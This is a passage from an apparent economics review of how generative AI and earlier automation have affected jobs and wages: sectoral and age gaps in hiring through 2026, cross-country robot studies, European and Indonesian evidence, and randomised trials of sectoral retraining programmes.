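Software has the clearest job losses, but also the most competing explanations for them. *AI could be suppressing wages for young workers* (2026) reports Brynjolfsson's March 2026 estimate that employment among entry-level developers had fallen by about 20 per cent. Mid-career developers were doing well enough. The Dallas Fed found that average weekly wages in computer systems design grew by 16.7 per cent from late 2022, against 7.5 per cent nationally, before adjusting for inflation. Having fewer low-paid juniors would raise the average, as in the office example, so this does not show that any given programmer got a large rise. The job losses may also have causes other than AI. Technology firms had excess staff to shed after the pandemic, and from 2022 American tax law made developers more expensive to employ by stopping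 firms from deducting the full cost of software development in the year they spent it.

Customer service has fewer such complications. Brynjolfsson found a relative decline in employment of about 15 per cent among young call-centre workers. In the customer support study of 2023, an AI assistant helped the newest agents most. Employers seem to have used this gain to hire fewer of them, though one might have expected them to want more. Other long-running changes in the industry, such as moving call centres abroad, could account for some of the decline.

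Finance is among the heaviest users of AI. In finance, information and professional services, payroll data and the national survey both show a gap of more than 20 points between young workers in the jobs most and least exposed to AI. This makes finance the best-supported case of a sector-specific loss, but the figure covers all three industries together, and the trouble in software may account for much of it.

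The evidence on health care is mixed. Thompson notes that employment of home health aides, who have little exposure to AI, held steady or rose. The gap between payroll data and the national survey is widest in health care and related public services. Because demand for care is growing, a hospital that uses AI for its paperwork may still need more receptionists and records staff. A clerk's prospects may depend as much on the industry as on the tasks, so a clerk may be safer in a hospital than in a bank.

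Construction has low exposure to AI but is sensitive to interest rates, so it should have suffered from 2022 onwards as rates rose. The building of data centres has worked against this by increasing demand for construction workers. AI may therefore be raising electricians' pay even if they do not use it, in which case comparisons that treat construction workers as an unaffected control group overstate the harm to office workers.

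### The gaps that have opened by late 2026

The evidence is strongest for a gap by age. American employers have hired fewer people aged 22 to 25 into occupations exposed to generative AI since about the end of 2022, and the gap was still widening in June 2026. British data show a similar fall in entry-level hiring. Generative AI probably caused some of this, since the losses are concentrated where people use it to replace tasks. After allowing for education, however, the American evidence is also consistent with a small effect.

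The employment gap between occupations more and less exposed to AI is large only for young workers. Across all ages, employment in exposed occupations has grown slowly or fallen slightly. The Next Web's *Apollo finds AI is hitting paychecks rather than payrolls* cites official figures in which jobs in 18 exposed occupations fell by 0.2 per cent while total employment rose by 0.8 per cent. Employment has also diverged between sectors, and 凤凰网 reports that by September 2026 well-paid technology and professional firms were cutting staff while hotels, restaurants and health care provided most of the new jobs. How much AI contributed to this is unknown.

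None of these studies shows that generative AI has widened overall pay inequality. If Azar and colleagues are right, AI is slowing pay growth in office occupations, which pay well on average. That would narrow the pay gap between graduates and other workers but widen the gap between junior and senior staff in the same office. The two effects could offset each other in a measure such as the 90/10 ratio.

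National pay figures cannot settle the question either. 凤凰网 reports that real wages and salaries in America fell by 0.4 per cent in the year to June 2026. Part of the slowdown reflects the shift of jobs towards lower-paid sectors. The labour share of the non-farm business sector fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, but it had been falling for decades before generative AI came into use.

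The hiring slump may be ending. Job advertisements on the website Indeed stopped falling year on year in September 2026, after almost four years of decline, and layoffs were very low, according to Berger's *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)* (2026). But EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026) reports that employers added only 29,000 jobs that month, with unemployment at 4.2 per cent. If young people in exposed occupations recover along with overall hiring, the general slump was probably to blame for their difficulties, but if they are left behind again, the evidence that AI is to blame will be considerably stronger.

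## Comparisons between countries and trials of retraining

Most of the evidence on generative AI and jobs comes from the United States, and the effects may differ in other countries, as they did with robots. Each robot reduced employment in American regions by about six jobs, while in Germany new service jobs made up for the lost factory jobs. This difference suggests that factors besides technology affect which workers lose out, and governments may be able to change those factors.

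### Robots in 17 countries

*Robots at Work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2015) covers 14 industries in 17 developed countries from 1993 to 2007. Over that period, the average country went from 0.58 to 1.48 robots per million hours worked, with the fastest growth in Germany, Denmark and Italy. After adjusting for quality, a robot in 2005 cost about a fifth of what it had in 1990.

In "Robots at Work", Graetz and Michaels tested whether output and hours changed more in the industries and countries where robots spread faster. Because a booming industry might buy more robots anyway, they also predicted robot purchases from the work people did in American industries in 1980. The prediction was higher for industries where more of that work, such as welding, could later be done by robots.

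Robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, which averaged 2 per cent. That comes to about 5 per cent over the 14 years, more than Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute to all automation in the United States over 36 years. The two figures measure different things, because output per hour also rises when workers have more machines.

The 2015 version of Graetz and Michaels's study found that robots did not significantly change total hours of work, although some estimates were negative and nearly significant. Hours fell for low-skilled workers and, to a lesser extent, for middle-skilled ones, but not for the highly skilled. The published version (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) reports that robots reduced low-skilled workers' share of employment. The 2015 version found no significant effect on the labour share. Later studies of individual firms found large falls in the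 labour share at firms that adopted robots, but industry averages also include the many firms that bought none.

These results are averages across countries. To isolate the effect of robots, Graetz and Michaels removed each country's overall trend, which also removed most of the influence of national unions, schools and taxes. Their estimates therefore cannot explain why Germany and America diverged.

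Their model suggests one reason. Robots increase an industry's hours of work if buyers respond to lower prices more readily than firms replace workers with robots. Few people will buy a car instead of a house because cars got cheaper, but many will switch from a French car to a German one if the German one becomes cheaper. So a country that automates early may gain jobs in an industry while its competitors lose them.

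*Productive Robots and Industrial Employment* similarly finds that countries with weaker innovation systems (the institutions that help firms develop and use new technology) replaced labour with robots more than countries with stronger ones, which raised their productivity relative to others, improved their trade balance and produced more at home. If this explains much of Germany's success, other countries cannot all copy it, because not every country can run a trade surplus.

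### European workers in the 2010s

Richiardi and colleagues studied working-age people in every EU country except Germany between 2010 and 2019. They measured digitalisation by the share of software and databases in each industry's capital and by robots per thousand employees. They also scored people's digital skills from 22 survey questions, such as whether someone had used a spreadsheet or written code.

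The EU survey used in the study follows each person for only four years, so the study simulated outcomes over the full decade. It first estimated how people's circumstances in 2016 predicted their work and income in 2019. It used these estimates to simulate 2019 results for people whom the survey had followed from 2013 to 2016, then repeated the step for people followed from 2010 to 2013.

People with a job in 2010 were about as likely to be in work in 2019 whether or not their industry had invested heavily in software or robots. Incomes hardly differed either. The largest effect was a gain of about 2 per cent over ten years for less educated workers in industries where the software share had risen by one standard deviation.

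Digital skills mattered more. Among people with low or medium education, a score one standard deviation higher raised the odds of being in work in 2019 by about 45 per cent, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 59 per cent. Digital skills had no clear effect among people who already had a job in 2010. This difference is the basis for Richiardi and colleagues' "conveyor belt" hypothesis that people learn digital skills on the job.

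The evidence is indirect. The survey has no questions on digital skills, so the study gave each person a score predicted from country, age, sex, education, occupation and employment status. The results therefore compare groups of people, not a jobseeker who can use a spreadsheet with a similar one who cannot. The sample also had too few people out of work to analyse separately, so the study inferred the effect for them from the difference between the whole sample and those in work. The estimates for those in work are very imprecise. For the less educated, they ranged across simulations from halving the odds of employment to nearly doubling them.

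They then simulated a Europe in which software, robots and digital skills had stopped advancing in 2010, and inequality was almost the same. But their "gross earnings" are the income of the whole household, which can include a partner's pay and benefits, so a fall in one worker's wage would be harder to detect. A decade also gives people time to find other jobs, so the result is compatible, as they acknowledge, with heavy losses in particular towns or firms.

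*Study on poverty and income inequality* (Khabirpour, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2024), produced under the same European Commission contract, assessed how ready the 27 member states are for a socially fair digital transition, based on jobs, digital skills, social protection and the digitalisation of businesses and public services. In nine countries, and in the EU as a whole, sectors that employ more computing specialists are expected to increase their share of jobs faster up to 2035. Graduates and non-manual workers have better digital skills everywhere, but the size of the gap varies by country, as do the coverage and adequacy of benefits. The study treats good skills and benefits as preparation, but does not test whether countries that had them in the past had less inequality after digitalising.

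### Unions, collective bargaining and minimum wages

*The impact of twin transition on income inequality and employment quality* (2025) shows how simple comparisons of countries can mislead. The "twin transition" is the combination of digital and green change. Digital jobs are more common in Europe's more equal countries, but the people who hold them are disproportionately near the top of the income scale. Green jobs are more common in the less equal countries but are spread more evenly across incomes. From national averages alone, one might conclude that digital jobs reduce inequality, and from data on workers alone, that they increase it.

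One likely reason is that countries differ in many ways at once. Denmark, Finland and Sweden lead the EU in AI use and also have strong unions, many graduates and generous benefits. Suppose robots eliminated no jobs in five countries with strong unions and many jobs in five with weak ones. If the first five also export the most cars, unions or exports could explain the difference equally well. Following the same ten countries for longer hardly helps, because neither unions nor exports change much from year to year.

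Richiardi and colleagues cite research by Kristal and Cohen suggesting that wage-setting institutions may affect inequality more than technology does, but they could not test this because such institutions changed too little in a decade. Strong unions may also lead firms to install more robots, since higher pay gives firms more reason to automate.

Economic theory does not settle whether these institutions reduce the harm to workers. If they stop pay from falling, employers may hire fewer people. Pay gaps among those in work would then narrow, but the gap between people with and without jobs would widen.

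The limited evidence fits this trade-off. Haapanala, Marx and Parolin compared 28 rich democracies between 1998 and 2019 and found that, as robots spread, industrial jobs for young and less educated people declined more in countries with stronger unions. Within Germany, there was weak evidence that unions limited factory job losses, but much of the adjustment still fell on young people. Unions may therefore protect the workers they already represent better than those looking for a first job. Generative AI also seems to reduce hiring more than it causes dismissals, so rules that protect existing staff might do little for the young people who have lost most so far.

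### Lower-income countries

Most workers in poorer countries have jobs that AI can do little to replace or assist. The IMF estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 per cent in emerging ones and 26 per cent in low-income countries. In 2025 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, considered only generative AI and estimated exposure at 34 per cent of employment in high-income countries and 11 per cent in low-income ones. Low exposure protects workers from displacement but also limits what they can gain. These estimates do not measure whether workers have the electricity, internet connections and training to use the tools.

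Evidence on earlier technology in Indonesia is more detailed. *The Heterogeneous Impacts of Digital Transformation and Investment on Indonesia's Labour Market* (Wihardja, Pradana and colleagues, 2024) extended earlier work by Jacoby and colleagues on internet access. According to a shorter summary by Wihardja and colleagues, when the share of households online in a district rose by 10 percentage points, the wage return to education rose by about 6 points for university, 3 for upper secondary school and 1 for lower secondary school.

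In Norway, the same rise in broadband availability raised graduates' pay by only about 0.2 per cent. Having a connection at home is a bigger change than being able to order one, but the gap between the two countries' results is still very large. The Indonesian pattern did not exist before the internet arrived, and it remained when Jacoby and colleagues controlled for local income and urbanisation. But households probably went online fastest in districts where demand for graduates was growing for other reasons, whereas in Norway a government plan largely determined when broadband expanded.

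Graduates gained slightly more from the internet in districts with higher high-school enrolment. If pay depended only on a race between education and technology, a larger supply of educated workers should have reduced their advantage. Ten points more enrolment adds about 0.06 points to the graduate gain from each point of internet access, a tenth of the basic effect. Better-educated districts may also attract the employers that make most use of the internet.

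Certified training looked more promising. Among workers with only primary education, those who had completed a certified course gained about 0.3 percentage points more in pay for each point of internet access, while graduates gained nothing extra. The benefit was large for workers aged 15 to 24 and nearly disappeared for those aged 25 to 54. But workers were not randomly assigned to these courses, so those who took them may have been more ambitious or had better employers. The survey does not record what the courses taught.

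Jobs in the middle of the pay scale declined too. The share of sales workers in employment outside farming fell from about 32 per cent in 2001–2005 to 27 per cent in 2016–2019, while that of managers, professionals and technicians rose from 9 to 15 per cent. The share of clerical workers hardly changed. Wihardja and colleagues link these shifts partly to the falling price of computer storage. That price fell at nearly the same rate in every province, so its effects are hard to distinguish from those of other changes. Indonesia also had a boom in coal and palm oil, which drew workers out of manufacturing and raised demand for services.

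The study also covered new investment projects in digital industries between 2010 and 2016. Each new project in digital manufacturing, such as a computer factory, lowered pay for the bottom 60 per cent of the industry's workers and raised it for the rest. It also cut the industry's employment by about 0.5 per cent. Women and less educated workers lost the most jobs. However, digital industries employed only about 1.2 per cent of workers, and the study covers only firms that make or sell digital products, not the shops, banks and farms that use them.

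Digital work can also replace lost jobs without offering much security. About 310,000 Indonesians turned to gig work, such as ride-hailing and online selling, between March and August 2020. In the first year of the pandemic, the income of gig workers in transport fell by 33.5 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent for other workers who used the internet. Labour law did not protect most gig workers.

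### Training for jobs in a particular sector

Retraining is the most common proposal for helping workers whom technology displaces, and it is easier to test than national institutions because researchers can assign places at random. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four American evaluations of sectoral programmes, with 6,465 participants. These programmes train people for a sector where local employers are hiring, such as computing, health care or manufacturing. They also teach them how to behave at work and in interviews, find them jobs and often stay in touch afterwards.

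Each programme screened applicants and then assigned places by lottery. The table shows how much more the winners, including those who dropped out, earned than the losers. It includes later results from two Arnold Ventures summaries, *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) and another from 2026.

| Programme | Participants | Length of training | Gain in year 2 | Latest gain | Cost per person |
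|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance (four providers) | Low-income adults | 2 to 32 weeks | 14% | 12% (about year 7) | $4,459 to $7,527 |
| Per Scholas, one of the four | Adults in New York, average age 31 | 15 weeks | 26% | 5% (year 10, not significant) | $4,459 |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study (three providers) | Low-income adults | 2 to 20 weeks | 29% | not measured | not given |
| Project Quest | Mostly Hispanic women in Texas | 1 to 3 years | slightly negative | 15% (year 11) | about $10,500 |
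| Year Up | People aged 18 to 24 | 1 year | 39% | 30% (year 7) | $23,135 |

The Project Quest figure leaves out what the colleges spent on teaching, and participants earned less at first because they were still studying. Year Up produced benefits of about $38,500 per person over five years, well above its cost. But one WorkAdvance provider, which trained New Yorkers to clean up environmental hazards, had little effect on earnings.

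The gains came mainly from better-paid jobs rather than higher employment. WorkAdvance more than doubled the share of participants working in the sector they had trained for. Its effect on employment had faded by years five and six, but its effect on earnings had not. At the 18-month survey, 46 per cent of Year Up's participants had a job paying at least $15 an hour, compared with 15 per cent of the control group. The uneven growth of sectors makes this kind of move from low-paid to high-paid industries valuable.

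Katz and colleagues offer several explanations for the programmes' results. Employers may provide too little training in skills that are useful elsewhere, because a rival can hire the worker away. Some also overlook applicants without degrees, whom a trusted programme can recommend. Two WorkAdvance providers at first put people straight into jobs and later trained them first. Comparing the two approaches suggests that the training itself matters, though people were not randomly assigned to them.

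The longest follow-up of Per Scholas shows that gains can fade. Participants earned 14 to 15 per cent more than the control group in years seven and eight, but only 6 and then 5 per cent more in years nine and ten, when the difference was no longer statistically significant. Over ten years they earned about $42,000 more in total, for a programme that costs about $8,000 in 2025 prices. The control group's pay rose about 10 per cent between years eight and nine. Years nine and ten fell between mid-2019 and mid-2023, when American pay rose fastest for low-paid workers, which may have helped the control group catch up. Arnold Ventures, which paid for the follow-up, notes that the estimates also become less precise over time. Both trials of Per Scholas took place at one site in the Bronx, and a trial elsewhere is under way.

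Experts also disagree about how to rate the evidence. Brookings' *Do sectoral training programs work?* criticises the What Works Clearinghouse, the US government's reviewer of education research, for crediting Project Quest and Year Up with only one or two positive effects each. According to the critique, the clearinghouse's rules are sometimes arbitrary, and it left out recent reports with better long-term results.

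### General retraining and older workers

Broader programmes have done worse. Katz and colleagues cite trials of three programmes for young people, including the federal Job Corps, in which earnings rose by less than 10 per cent after three to four years, compared with about 40 per cent for Year Up over a similar period. Government training for adults and for people who had lost their jobs has a mixed record, with few large and lasting gains.

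Some of this difference may reflect who enrolled. WorkAdvance applicants had to pass reading and maths tests, and usually a drug test. Per Scholas looked for people who could complete the course but were not qualified enough to find a job easily without it. The control group passed the same screening, so it does not bias the trials, but the results apply only to people who would be admitted. A programme open to everyone could have much smaller effects.

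None of the four evaluations focused on older workers who had lost a long-held job. A worker who loses a $22-an-hour factory job and can find only a $15-an-hour shop job earns $7 an hour less. If training raised his new pay by 12 to 15 per cent, as it did for participants in WorkAdvance and Per Scholas, he would recover about $2 of that. An older worker also has fewer years left to benefit. Project Quest's earnings gains probably don't outweigh its costs until the ninth year, when someone who started at 58 would be 67.

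Older workers are also less likely to have the digital skills that many courses build on. In 2023, 44 per cent of EU residents aged 55 to 64 had at least basic digital skills, against 70 per cent of those aged 25 to 34, according to Eurostat figures cited by Richiardi and colleagues. About 47 per cent of EU adults took part in training in 2022, up from 44 per cent in 2016, and the EU's target is 60 per cent by 2030. Even if the EU meets that target, most of the training is likely to go to people who already have jobs.

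Trials with a few hundred places also cannot show the effects of training many thousands of people. Trainees may take jobs that other applicants would have got. In a French experiment, job-search help for young people improved their chances of finding work partly by reducing those of other jobseekers, mainly where unemployment was high. Katz and colleagues expect this effect to be smaller in sectors that are short of staff.

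The sectors that are short of staff have changed since the trials. Per Scholas trained people for jobs such as help-desk technician, and Year Up for entry-level posts in computing and finance. Since late 2022, employers have cut hiring of young people most in those fields. Per Scholas adapted once before, moving from teaching computer repair in the early 2000s to a wider range of computing skills by the 2010s. Health care, for which Project Quest trains people, has kept adding jobs.
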